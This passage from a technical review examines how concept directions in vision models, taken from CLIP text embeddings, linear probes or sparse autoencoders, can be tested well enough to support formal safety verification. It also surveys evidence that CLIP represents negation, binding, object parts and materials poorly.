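On the RIVAL10 test images, the map from ResNet18 to CLIP has a mean squared error of 0.963 and an R² of 0.786. The first figure is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of CLIP's vectors, which Mangal and colleagues do not state. R², the coefficient of determination, removes the scale by comparing the map with a very simple alternative:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / (squared error of always predicting the average embedding)

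The map thus accounts for 78.6% of the variation among CLIP's embeddings of these images. The remaining 21.4% is a ratio of squared distances, so the typical error is √0.214, or about 0.46, of an embedding's typical distance from the average embedding.

Mangal and colleagues call this fit high, which is fair for an average over the whole 512-dimensional space. But each concept occupies only one direction in that space, and the average does not show which directions the errors are in. The unexplained 21.4% of the variance might be mostly photographic style, which no requirement mentions, or it might include most of what CLIP represents about wet surfaces. Calculating R² separately along each concept direction would help show which, and would need no labels.

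The map may also be less accurate for concepts than the figure suggests. RIVAL10 has only ten classes, and much of the variation among its embeddings is presumably between classes. A map that simply turned each image's embedding into CLIP's average vector for its class might still reach a fairly high R². Such a map would give every truck a high strength for wheels, even one photographed from above with its wheels out of sight.

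### Faithful alignment

Mangal and colleagues call two embedding spaces faithfully aligned if there is a map r such that

r(encoder(x)) = g(x) for every image x.

If such a map existed, the translated ResNet18 embeddings would give exactly the same concept strengths as CLIP's. This condition is demanding because ResNet18 would have to give different embeddings to any two images that CLIP embeds differently.

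Two test images show the condition failing in the running example. The first shows a plane, which CLIP's zero-shot classifier labels "plane" and the ResNet18 labels "ship". When the zero-shot classifier receives the translated ResNet18 embedding instead of CLIP's own, it also returns "ship". The second shows a ship, which CLIP labels correctly and the ResNet18 labels "frog". Given the translated embedding, the zero-shot classifier also returns "frog". These images rule out only the map that Mangal and colleagues fitted, but its R² of 0.786 makes it seem unlikely that any affine map would be faithful.

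These failures are partly useful for verification. Concept strengths are supposed to describe what the ResNet18 represents, and in both cases the translated embedding reproduces the ResNet18's own mistake, which strengths taken from CLIP would have hidden. But when a strength is low, the ResNet18's encoder may have lost the concept, or the map may have failed to translate it. Mangal and colleagues do not separate these two causes. They test the whole chain from image to strength by measuring satisfaction rates, and accept any combination of encoder and map that passes.

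### Probes trained on labelled images

The other route does without CLIP. A probe is a small linear classifier that takes the output of one layer and predicts whether a concept is present. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept and images that do not.
2. Run them through the network, leaving its weights unchanged, and record the output h of the chosen layer.
3. Train a vector v and a constant c so that σ(v·h + c) is close to 1 for images with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
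4. Use v as the concept's direction.

Researchers call v a concept activation vector. The concept models that Schwalbe and colleagues use for their fuzzy rules serve a similar purpose at every position in the image.

A probe has a threshold, unlike a text direction. An image counts as containing the concept if v·h + c is greater than 0. A requirement can therefore state that an octagon is present without using the list of comparison concepts that hasCon needs. The condition is also linear, which suits a verifier.

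The labelled images must vary the concept independently of the features that normally accompany it. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) studied traffic signs. Only one class of real sign is octagonal, and it always carries the word STOP, so a probe trained on real photographs might detect the word instead of the shape. They therefore generated 7,227 images that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. For each concept, they trained five linear classifiers and averaged their weights.

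The F1 score combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Across five networks trained on German traffic signs, the octagon probes scored between 0.988 and 1.0, and the circle probes between 0.967 and 1.0. For symbols such as a speed limit or a "no overtaking" sign, the average scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.65. Some of these symbol probes may have had too few examples, since the dataset guarantees only 15 images per symbol, about nine of them for training. The low scores therefore don't show that the networks fail to represent the symbols. All the scores come from generated images, and real photographs may be harder.

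A probe is valid only for the network it was built on. Dankworth and colleagues retrained their networks on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors, without updating the probes. For VGG-16, a large convolutional network, retraining raised the F1 score for recognising signs from 0.88 to 0.99, but the score of its circle probe fell from 1.0 to 0.45. The affine map presumably has the same weakness, since it also depends on a particular set of weights. After each update of a network, engineers would have to rebuild and retest every probe and map before they could rely on an old specification.

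### Choosing the layer

Simple visual concepts such as colours and shapes may be clearest in a network's early layers and fade in the later ones, so Dankworth and colleagues train their probes on up to three layers per network. However, probes on different layers may not measure the same thing. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compared concept activation vectors for the same concept across layers and found them inconsistent, although they were more alike than random vectors. Even vectors optimised for consistency were not fully consistent. Results from two layers can also conflict about whether a concept makes a class more likely. The paper speculates that each layer represents a different component of the concept.

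A specification should therefore name the layer along with the concept, since a proof about "octagon" in an early layer may not hold for "octagon" in the final embedding. The choice of layer also affects how much computation the proof needs, because a verifier has to analyse everything between that layer and the output. Only a single linear layer follows the ResNet18's final embedding, but if the probe sits several blocks earlier, the verifier also has to handle all the non-linear operations in between. Proving anything about a concept at the layer where it is best detected may therefore take too much computation.

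### Decoded concepts and used concepts

A high probe score shows that a simple classifier can decode the concept from the network's internal vectors. The label the network outputs may still not depend on the concept.

In the running example, the ResNet18's label depends only on which of ten scores is highest, and therefore on at most nine independent differences between scores. Each difference is a linear function of the 512 embedding entries, so the embedding can change in at least 503 dimensions without affecting the label. A concept whose direction lies entirely within those dimensions could be decoded perfectly and still have no influence on the label.

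With a linear head, the influence of a direction is easy to calculate. Moving the embedding by an amount s along v changes the truck score's lead over the car score by

s · (A_truck − A_car) · v

where A_truck and A_car are the rows of A for the two classes. If the product of the last two factors is close to zero, the direction has almost no effect on the choice between truck and car. With a non-linear head, the effect can differ from image to image.

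An experiment by Dankworth and colleagues illustrates the gap between decoding a concept and using it. They trained networks on traffic signs with a small coloured rectangle pasted onto the left side of each image, in a different colour for each class, so a network could learn the class from the rectangle alone. On the original test data, a vision transformer trained this way had an F1 score of 0.13, against 0.92 for one trained without the rectangles. For ResNet-8, a small residual network, the scores were 0.30 and 0.83. The two biased networks had evidently come to rely on something other than the octagon, yet the octagon probes on them scored above 0.99.

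The same gap limits what a strength predicate can show. If every truck embedding contains information about wheels, "truck implies wheels > ears" will hold whether or not the head uses that information. Mangal and colleagues regard such predicates as formal explanations of the model's decisions, but "consistency checks" seems a better description, since they require only that the label and the decoded concepts agree. Dankworth and colleagues similarly warn that a network can satisfy their own rules vacuously or because of a spurious correlation.

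### The dispute over text and labels

Dankworth and colleagues object to the text-based method of Mangal and colleagues. They argue that text similarity is imprecise for similar terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon", and that the method restricts the analysis to one layer.

The first objection has some geometric support. Whether "octagon" is stronger than "circle" in an image depends on the difference between the two concept vectors, each scaled to length 1. That difference has a length of 1 if their cosine similarity is 0.5, but only 0.32 at 0.95 and 0.14 at 0.99. The closer the terms, the smaller the error in z that can reverse the result, and the errors of the affine map are not small. But Dankworth and colleagues raise the objection in their review of related work and do not test CLIP on circles and octagons. Their excellent probe scores show that labels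 solve the problem for generated signs, but not how badly text performs.

The second objection seems weaker, because the theorem that lets Mangal and colleagues leave the encoder out of the proof holds for any division of the network into encoder and head. They could therefore fit the affine map to an earlier layer. That would make the proof harder, but so would using a probe on that layer. If a requirement combines concepts from several layers, the verifier has to start from the earliest of those layers, however the directions were obtained.

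Despite these objections, the text route saves a lot of labelling work. RIVAL10 has about 26,000 images with 18 attributes each, or about 470,000 yes-or-no labels, and a noticeable share of them are wrong. The text route needs 1,242 captions for the same 18 concepts, and a short program can write them. Generating images also saves labelling, as the traffic-sign experiment shows, but signs are flat and come from a fixed catalogue. A wet road or a half-hidden pedestrian is much harder to generate convincingly.

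For safety requirements, however, using text saves less work than one would expect from these numbers. The direction for "wet road" must still be checked to confirm that it corresponds to wet roads. The most convincing check uses labelled images, and once those are available, training a probe takes little extra work. It therefore makes sense to use text to screen a long list of candidate concepts and to train probes for the few on which a safety requirement depends. Images on which the text-derived direction and the probe disagree would be a good place to start looking for errors.

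### Directions from sparse autoencoders and model weights

Both routes begin with a list of words, but some recent work instead searches the model for whatever directions it contains. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes this dictionary as the weights of the decoder, the part of the network that reconstructs the embedding. Training needs no labels. Lee and colleagues obtained their "baseball" and "policeman" directions this way.

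The directions come without names, so naming them requires labels or text. *SPARC* (2025) tests 432 labelled concepts, each with at least 50 positive examples, from Open Images, a large collection of annotated photographs, and finds the single dictionary entry that best predicts each concept. Text can also be used to name directions, but according to *Sparse CLIP* (2026), most sparse autoencoders for CLIP learn only from the image side and lose the connection to text. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work which found that an autoencoder trained on both sides tends to use different entries for the same concept in images and in text. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the difference between image and text directions, so they train one autoencoder for each side and match the entries afterwards.

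For verification, instability is probably the bigger problem. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that autoencoders trained on similar datasets can produce entirely different dictionaries. It adds that an entry that seems to represent a concept may stay inactive when the concept is present. A requirement whose condition depends on such an entry could then hold vacuously.

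Gentile and colleagues avoid training data altogether by analysing CLIP's weights. CLIP's image encoder contains many attention heads, units that move information between parts of the image. For each head, they take the matrix W that determines what information it moves, and factor it by singular value decomposition:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are the directions the head reads from, the columns of V are the directions it writes to, and the diagonal of Σ gives the strength of each connection. In the last four layers of a large CLIP model, this yields 4,096 pairs of directions. The researchers then describe each direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors. For example, one direction is a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

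Strengthening or weakening individual directions reduced the influence of unwanted concepts and improved classification without retraining. Unlike a probe score alone, this result is evidence that CLIP uses these directions. The names still come from CLIP's text encoder and inherit its imprecision. The ResNet18 in the running example has no attention heads, so applying these directions to it would still require the affine map.

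## Testing whether a concept is represented well enough to verify

CLIP's text encoder returns a vector for any phrase, even a meaningless one, so every concept on a list gets a direction whether or not the model represents the concept. A verifier can run even when the direction is bad. Before a proof, someone therefore has to check the concept strengths against real images and decide which concepts are represented well enough to use.

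### The acceptance test in the running example

Mangal and colleagues judge the concept map by the strength predicates that it ought to satisfy. Their procedure has five steps:

1. For each class, use the RIVAL10 labels to calculate the share of training images that show each concept.
2. Count a concept as relevant to the class if this share is above 70%, and as irrelevant otherwise.
3. Pair every relevant concept with every irrelevant one. Each pair gives a strength predicate that should hold for the class.
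4. Measure the satisfaction rate of each predicate, which is the share of the class's test images on which it holds.
5. Pass on to the proof only the predicates that hold on more than 95% of the class's training images.

Six concepts are relevant to trucks: wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. The other twelve are irrelevant, which gives 6 × 12 = 72 predicates, such as "wheels > wings" and "metallic > tail". All ten classes together give 522. The image labels serve only to produce this list. In practice, Mangal and colleagues expect experts to write the predicates directly, so the test would need no concept labels.

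With strengths taken from CLIP alone, the satisfaction rates for trucks were consistently high, except for predicates involving "text". Results were similar for cars and the other classes, and for strengths computed from the ResNet18 through the affine map. Mangal and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the concept map is good.

The results look worse under the 95% filter, which left only 37 of the 72 truck predicates in the proofs about CLIP itself. In twelve of the 72, text is the stronger concept, so at least 23 of the 35 missing predicates concern the other five truck concepts. Some of the rates described as "consistently high" were evidently too low to pass the filter.

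The researchers call the surviving predicates "statistically significant", although the filter involves no significance test. Sampling error is small, since a class has about 2,100 training images on average, enough to make a measured rate of 95% accurate to within about one percentage point. A bigger concern is that they fitted the affine map on the same images, which may slightly inflate the ResNet18's rates. Measuring the rates on held-out images would avoid this.

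Comparing the two sets of rates can help locate a fault. For example, "text" fails even in CLIP alone, so the ResNet18 and the affine map can't be the whole explanation. The captions may give a poor direction, or the expectation behind the predicates may be wrong.

### Recognising trucks without registering wheels

An affine map that returned only CLIP's average vector for an image's class would give every truck image the same strengths, for example 0.27 for wheels and 0.18 for ears. The predicate "wheels > ears" would then hold on 100% of truck images and pass the filter, and a verifier might well prove that "truck" implies "wheels > ears". But the strength for "wheels" would depend only on the image's class, so the proof would establish almost nothing.

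The filter can even favour such a map over one that measures only what is visible. Suppose that text is visible on 75% of truck photographs. A map that measured only visible text would rank text above wings on those photographs. Neither is visible on the remaining 25%. If their order there is random, the predicate holds on half of them, which gives a satisfaction rate of 75% + 12.5% = 87.5%, and the filter would reject the map. Under the same assumption, a concept has to be visible in more than 90% of a class's images to pass, while the relevance rule requires only 70%.

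Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found this problem in CUB, a widely used benchmark of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, they studied concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts and then compute the class label from them. CUB's standard concept labels come from a majority vote within each species, so all images of a species have the same concept labels. A model can therefore reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and outputting that species' concept labels.

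Annotators' labels for individual photographs agree with the species labels in only about 82% of cases, yet two common types of model reached about 95% accuracy on the species labels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that models can exceed 82% by so much only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. Part of the disagreement is noise, since a single crowd worker labelled each photograph, but agreement rose only to 84% when the researchers kept just the labels the workers were most certain of.

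High accuracy on the final label is no better evidence that a model represents the concepts. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) trained concept bottleneck models on concept labels from vision-language models instead of experts. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the models predicted a person's gender from 39 other attributes. Every model had an F1 score of at least 0.95 on this task. For the concepts, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.75 with expert labels but only 0.32 to 0.51 with machine labels. Values well below 0.5 would be worse than guessing, which is odd enough that the gap between the models is probably more reliable than the values themselves.

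### Images of one class with and without the concept

To separate the concept from the class, one can hold the class fixed and vary only whether the concept is visible. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for CLIP. They chose a class, a concept that normally goes with it and a second class that never shows the concept. They then formed three subsets of images:

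- images of the first class in which the concept is visible
- images of the first class in which it is not visible
- images of the second class

Each combination consisted of a first class, a concept and a second class, such as the Ford Model T, "wheel" and "turnstile". There were ten combinations for ImageNet, ten for CUB and nine for MonumAI, a collection of 908 photographs of monuments labelled with features such as pointed arches. For each combination, images were drawn at random, and the draw was repeated ten times. The subsets' average CLIP scores for the concept were then compared. The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

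| Dataset | First class, concept visible | First class, concept not visible | Second class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

On ImageNet, removing the concept while keeping the class lowered the average score by 0.17. Changing the class lowered it by a further 4.36, about 26 times as much. On CUB, the images without the concept scored slightly higher than those with it.

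The failure rate is the share of cases in which the subset without the concept had a higher average score than the subset with it. Because the rate compares averages, a value of 0.40 does not mean that CLIP misjudges 40% of images. Averaging removes much of the variation between images and should make a real difference easier to find, so a rate of 0.40 to 0.50 is particularly poor when chance alone gives 0.50. Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared single images of the first class. The area under the ROC curve was 0.550 for MonumAI, 0.495 for ImageNet and 0.485 for CUB, so the score hardly separated images with the concept from images without it.

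*Text2Concept* reports an average area of 0.8 for RIVAL10 attributes, which seems to conflict with these figures. It used a different network and different concepts, but the choice of images may matter more. If its images with and without wheels came from all ten classes, most of those without wheels showed animals or ships, so recognising the class was enough to separate many of them from the images with wheels.

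The experiment has weaknesses. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the images without the concept include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. The concept labels for CUB came from Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects in images from text descriptions, and some are presumably wrong. The experiment also examines each concept's score separately, while a strength predicate compares two scores and is unaffected by a close-up that raises both equally. The results therefore show that high satisfaction rates are not enough to trust the predicates in the running example, though they don't prove that those predicates are meaningless.

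### A stronger test

The predicates of Mangal and colleagues can be combined with the image subsets of Kazmierczak and colleagues in a single test:

1. Write down the predicates and the highest acceptable error rate before looking at any results.
2. For each class and relevant concept, collect photographs of that class that show the concept and photographs that do not. Leave out any that helped to fit the affine map or train a probe.
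3. Match the photographs in pairs with similar framing, one with the concept and one without, and use each photograph only once.
4. For the predicate "wheels > ears", calculate the margin strength(wheels) − strength(ears) for both photographs. If the margin is at least as large in the photograph without wheels, count an error.
5. Divide the errors by the number of pairs, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate that allows for the number of predicates tested.
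6. Accept the predicate if this limit is below the highest acceptable error rate and the predicate also holds on nearly all photographs that show the concept.

A map that only recognises trucks has an error rate of about 50% or more in this test, however high its satisfaction rates are. Each concept has several predicates, and the highest of their error rates can be used as the concept's error rate.

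The confidence limit is necessary because a low error rate on a few pairs may be luck. For an error rate p measured on n pairs, the Wilson formula gives the upper limit

U = [p + z²/(2n) + z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z depends on the accepted risk that the true error rate lies above U. For a single predicate and a risk of 5%, z is 1.64. If each of the 522 predicates carries a 5% risk, about 26 that should fail could pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the total risk of 5% by the number of predicates, which lowers the risk for each to about 0.01% and raises z to 3.73. The correction remains valid when predicates depend on each other, as the twelve about wheels do, although it is then stricter than necessary.

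To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "wheels > ears" produces 24 errors in 200 pairs of truck photographs, an error rate of 12%, and the highest acceptable rate is 20%.

| Predicates tested | Pairs | Errors | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 24 | 16.3% | pass |
| 10 | 200 | 24 | 19.2% | pass |
| 522 | 200 | 24 | 23.1% | fail |
| 522 | 400 | 48 | 19.4% | pass |

With the same 24 errors, a predicate passes if it is one of ten that an expert named beforehand, but fails if it is one of 522 generated automatically. Testing a short list of predicates chosen for good reasons therefore requires far fewer photographs.

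Photographs without the concept will usually be hard to find. RIVAL10 has about 500 test images per class, and a relevant concept is missing from fewer than 30% of a class's training images. If the same is true of the test images, a typical class will yield fewer than 150 pairs, and wheels on trucks will probably yield far fewer.

Label errors are a more serious problem. Suppose that the RIVAL10 omission rate of about one in six applies to wheels, and that 90 of 100 trucks have visible wheels. About 14 of those 90 would lack the wheel label and be grouped with the ten trucks that have no visible wheels. More than half of the images in this "without wheels" group would then show wheels, so even a perfect concept map would appear to have an error rate of about 30%. Someone therefore has to recheck every image in the group before the test. The same effect may have raised some of the failure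 rates that Kazmierczak and colleagues report.

### Covering the part and scrambling the names

Covering the concept in a photograph avoids the need to search for images without it and keeps the framing the same in both pictures. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. As a control, they also blurred random areas and unrelated parts, because any blur can change a score.

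They tested two models. One computes each concept score, on a scale from −1 to 1, from a small patch of the image. Blurring the part a concept describes lowered its score by 0.437 on average, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area. The other, a concept embedding model, uses the whole image and gives scores from 0 to 1. Its scores fell by only 0.034, or 0.017 more than with a random blur. Yet the blur changed this model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model did respond to the missing part, even though the concept scores that a user would inspect barely changed.

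Limiting the model to small patches did not fully solve the problem either. When the patch-based model was trained on species labels, its evidence for body, wing and tail concepts often came from the bird's head, which is highly distinctive of the species. A concept direction can therefore respond to a real part of the image but have the wrong name.

The attribute outlines in RIVAL10 allow the same experiment on the ResNet18. Blurring a truck's wheels should reduce the margin of wheels over ears by more than blurring an area of the same size elsewhere. This works for parts, but there is no obvious region to blur for "tall" or "long".

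Scrambling the concept names is another useful control. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each image, and accuracy on CUB rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. When they randomly reassigned the concept names, it fell to 53.5%, and they conclude that the names matter. However, they labelled their training images by searching each one only for concepts associated with its true class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, the labels contained information about the true class, and scrambling the names removed that information too. In the paired test, the equivalent control is to replace the direction for wheels with the one for "metallic". If the error rate barely changes, the direction is not specific to wheels.

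Probes trained on labelled images also need these controls. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only co-occur with the concept. It compares each probe with a decoy probe deliberately trained on such features. If a probe for wheels closely resembles a decoy trained on asphalt, its accuracy does not show that it detects wheels.

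### Who sets the threshold

Mangal and colleagues explain why they filter the predicates but not why they chose thresholds of 70% and 95%. Those figures are reasonable for a demonstration, but the acceptable error rate for a safety requirement should depend on what happens when the model gets the concept wrong. Missing a pedestrian is worse than failing to read the lettering on a truck. The people responsible for the safety of the whole system can best judge this, with advice from experts on the concepts. The model's developers should not set the limit alone, because they have an interest in a lenient one.

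To show with 95% confidence that the error rate of one predicate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 pairs without a single error. To show this for 522 predicates all at once, with the same overall confidence, the tester needs 921 error-free pairs for each. A limit this strict therefore requires either paying for many photographs or testing fewer predicates.

The photographs also have to come from the conditions in which the model will operate. Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with expert labels on several datasets. On CUB, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects, its precision was 0.18 and its recall 0.64. CLIP had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.58 on CUB, and both were about 0.3 on Shapes3D. Colours and simple shapes are common concepts, so the researchers suspect that the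 images' artificial look contributed to the errors. A concept that passes on daylight photographs may likewise fail on photographs taken at night.

### After a failed test

The 95% filter is meant to keep poorly represented concepts out of the proofs, but it also removes predicates that fail for a different reason. Suppose the captions and the affine map are fine, but the ResNet18 ignores wheels and labels trucks by the road beneath them. "Wheels > ears" would then probably fall below 95% and be dropped, even though its failure reveals the fault that the requirement was meant to catch. Mangal and colleagues say they prefer the surviving predicates partly because these are more likely to hold. That preference is dangerous for a safety requirement, and the rejected predicates should be published with their error rates.

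The next step is to find which part failed. If CLIP's own strengths also fail the test, the captions or the predicate should be checked. If only the translated strengths fail, the fault is in the ResNet18 or the affine map, and a probe trained directly on the ResNet18 can help decide which. If the probe succeeds on new images, the network represents the concept but the map loses it.

Weak concepts can sometimes be repaired. Debole and colleagues suggest collecting manual labels specifically for low-quality concepts, and *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) likewise aims to refine concepts from vision-language models with as few labels as possible. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to repair the CLIP score by separating the contribution of the object from that of its surroundings. On ImageNet, this raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.495 to 0.596, but about four in ten comparisons would still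 be wrong, far too many for the 20% limit in the illustration.

A repaired concept has to be tested again on new photographs. If engineers keep rewording the captions until the concept passes on the old photographs, they have fitted the captions to those photographs, and the confidence limit is no longer valid. If the concept still fails on the new photographs, the requirement remains unproved and has to stay on the list of open safety questions.

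## Which concepts are represented poorly, and why

Some concepts are much more likely than others to fail the test. Researchers have documented that vision-language embeddings do badly at representing negation, spatial relations and which attributes belong to which objects, and that labels for materials and abstract ideas often match their images poorly. The remedy depends on the cause. A concept may be rare in the training data, training may not have rewarded representing it, or a single vector may not have enough capacity to represent it.

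### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples drawn from photographs, videos and medical images. One task gives the model an image and four captions, only one of which is true, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Some captions describe an object as present, some describe one as absent, and some do both, as in "This image includes a car but not a bus". The model picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the image.

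When choosing the true caption for a photograph, the original CLIP was right 39% of the time on COCO. On VOC2007, it was right 82% of the time when the true caption affirmed an object, but only 3% of the time when the true caption denied one. The 3% is far below chance because the word "not" has little effect on CLIP's scores. For an image with a dog and no cat, CLIP scores the false caption "This image does not include a dog" above the true caption "This image does not include a cat", because the dog is visible. When Alhamoud and colleagues embedded 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each object, CLIP's vectors for the two groups overlapped.

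Accuracy did not improve with a larger CLIP model (632 million parameters instead of 86 million) or with the more recent SigLIP and AIMV2. ConCLIP, which was trained specifically on negation, separates negated captions from affirmative ones, but it places "no dog" and "no cat" at almost the same point. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes the problem as unresolved.

Models that answer questions about images also handle negation poorly. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) negated the questions in existing datasets to obtain 7,379 two-choice questions, and all seven model families they tested struggled with them. As model size increased, accuracy first fell and then rose, so the problem may be shrinking in the largest models. Requirements written in Con_spec can avoid some of this difficulty because "not" is a logical operator there and does not have to appear in a caption.

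### Position, binding and counting

Binding means linking an attribute to the right object, for example recognising that the car is red and the van is blue. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on binding, spatial relations and negation. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. CLEVR-bind uses computer-generated shapes. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on deliberately misleading captions.

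| Model | Binding (CLEVR-bind) | Position (WhatsUp) | Position (COCO) | Negation (NegBench, COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.2 | 30.5 | 48.9 | 41.5 |
| NegCLIP | 21.8 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 31.4 |
| CoCa | 19.2 | 24.5 | 48.6 | 21.6 |
| BLIP | 11.1 | 24.4 | 48.5 | 20.5 |
| SigLIP | 13.3 | 26.0 | 47.4 | 26.3 |

CoCa, BLIP and SigLIP appeared in 2022 and 2023, after CLIP, but all three score lower than CLIP in every column. The comparison includes no embedding model from 2025 or 2026, so it can't show whether the latest ones have improved.

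An image embedding may contain binding information even when the model scores low on binding. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP could distinguish a correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", from the same caption with the colours swapped. On three computer-generated datasets, accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.56, where guessing gives 0.50.

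They then trained linear probes on the image embeddings alone, without the captions. Each probe had to output the attribute of one particular object in a two-object scene. The probes were right for 95% to 99% of test images, compared with 12% or 25% for guessing. The test images combined objects and attributes in ways absent from the training images, so the probes could not have memorised the combinations. For comparison, the researchers trained an encoder to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on its image embeddings reached only 66%.

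CLIP's image embeddings therefore contain the binding information, at least for simple scenes, but it is lost when they are compared with text embeddings. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching by applying a single linear transformation to the text embeddings. An engineer who needs the concept "red car" in scenes with other vehicles would probably do better with a probe than with a caption.

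There is less evidence on counting. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP was weak at it. Kang and colleagues list it among CLIP's known problems but leave it out of their analysis. They do report a related result for COCO photographs, where the similarity between an image and the name of any one object in it falls as the number of labelled objects rises. Beyond six to eight objects, which many street scenes exceed, the similarity is about as low as that between object names and images of random noise.

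### Fine detail, materials and abstract terms

The best evidence that CLIP represents parts of objects poorly is an experiment by Kazmierczak and colleagues, in which the model's score for a part hardly changed when the part was not visible. Koishigarina and colleagues cite earlier work which found that CLIP's image encoder favours the overall content of an image and often misses the details that distinguish similar objects.

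A weak score for a concept can have two different explanations, and Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, measured them separately. They used 58,761 historical photographs from three collections, labelled with terms from the Art and Architecture Thesaurus, a standard vocabulary for museums and archives. Depending on the collection, there were between 85 and 378 terms with at least 20 photographs each. For each term, they calculated two quantities:

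- visual coherence, the average cosine similarity between pairs of photographs that carry the term
- text–image alignment, the cosine similarity between the text vector of the term and the average vector of its photographs

The two measures were almost uncorrelated. Photographs of a concept may therefore be scattered across the embedding space, or they may lie close together while the concept's text vector points somewhere else. Terms whose photographs lay close together but whose text vector pointed elsewhere were hard to retrieve in all three collections. In two of them, these terms did even worse than terms that scored badly on both measures.

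Photographs for material terms clustered tightly, but their labels were the worst aligned. This suggests that a probe might detect concepts such as "metallic" and "wet", from the running example, where a caption fails. However, materials made up less than a tenth of the terms in each collection, so the finding is based on few examples.

More specific terms formed tighter clusters than broad ones, but CLIP did not retrieve them better. For abstract terms, Sebastian and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which caption-like queries, such as "people chopping vegetables", returned a correct image in first place five times as often as conceptual ones, such as "working class life". Photographs of working-class life may have very little in common visually. The same is probably true of "dangerous junction", a concept that a safety engineer might want to use.

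Fine-tuning CLIP on the historical photographs improved alignment much more than coherence. It moved labels closer to their photographs but did much less to bring scattered photographs together. The study used only black-and-white photographs, so its numbers probably don't apply directly to a car's camera. It also used only one CLIP model, from 2021, so it doesn't show whether newer models do better.

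### Scarce training data

CLIP represents rare concepts less well than common ones. Sebastian and colleagues cite earlier work on historical photographs in which CLIP retrieved "aircraft" well but "war bonds" and "sailboats" poorly. Counting how often a concept appears overall can still miss gaps, because a common concept may be almost absent from one class.

Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, measure this with class–concept coverage, the share of a class's training images that show a given concept. For class y and concept k, it is

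C(y, k) = (1 / n_y) · Σ a(i, k)

The sum runs over the n_y training images of class y, and a(i, k) is 1 if image i shows the concept and 0 otherwise. For datasets with graded labels, a(i, k) can be any number between 0 and 1. Mangal and colleagues use the same quantity to decide which concepts are relevant to a class.

A concept can appear often in a dataset but never in one of its classes. Suppose two classes are the same size and 30% of all images show a wet surface. Wet surfaces could appear in 30% of each class, or in 60% of one class and none of the other. In the second case, the model has no examples of wet surfaces for one of the classes.

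Ahammed and colleagues calculated the coverage of every class–concept pair in CelebA, CUB and Derm7pt, a small collection of skin lesion images labelled by experts. For each pair, they trained a linear probe on a frozen encoder and measured how well it recognised the concept within that class. They then compared the results for the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage with those for the quarter with the lowest. The gaps in the table are differences in macro-F1, a version of the F1 score that gives rare and common labels equal weight.

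| Dataset | Class–concept pairs | Coverage below 0.05 | Gap, frozen DINOv3 | Gap after training on concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 78 | 26.9% | 0.087 | 0.094 |
| CUB | 62,400 | 67.2% | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| Derm7pt | 56 | 33.9% | 0.051 | 0.084 |

The high figure for CUB should be interpreted with care because the dataset has about 27 training images per species, so a coverage below 0.05 usually means one image or none. For 53.9% of the pairs, there are no images, and Ahammed and colleagues acknowledge that some of these combinations may not exist in nature. Lacking examples of a combination that does not exist, such as a blue crow, does not harm the model.

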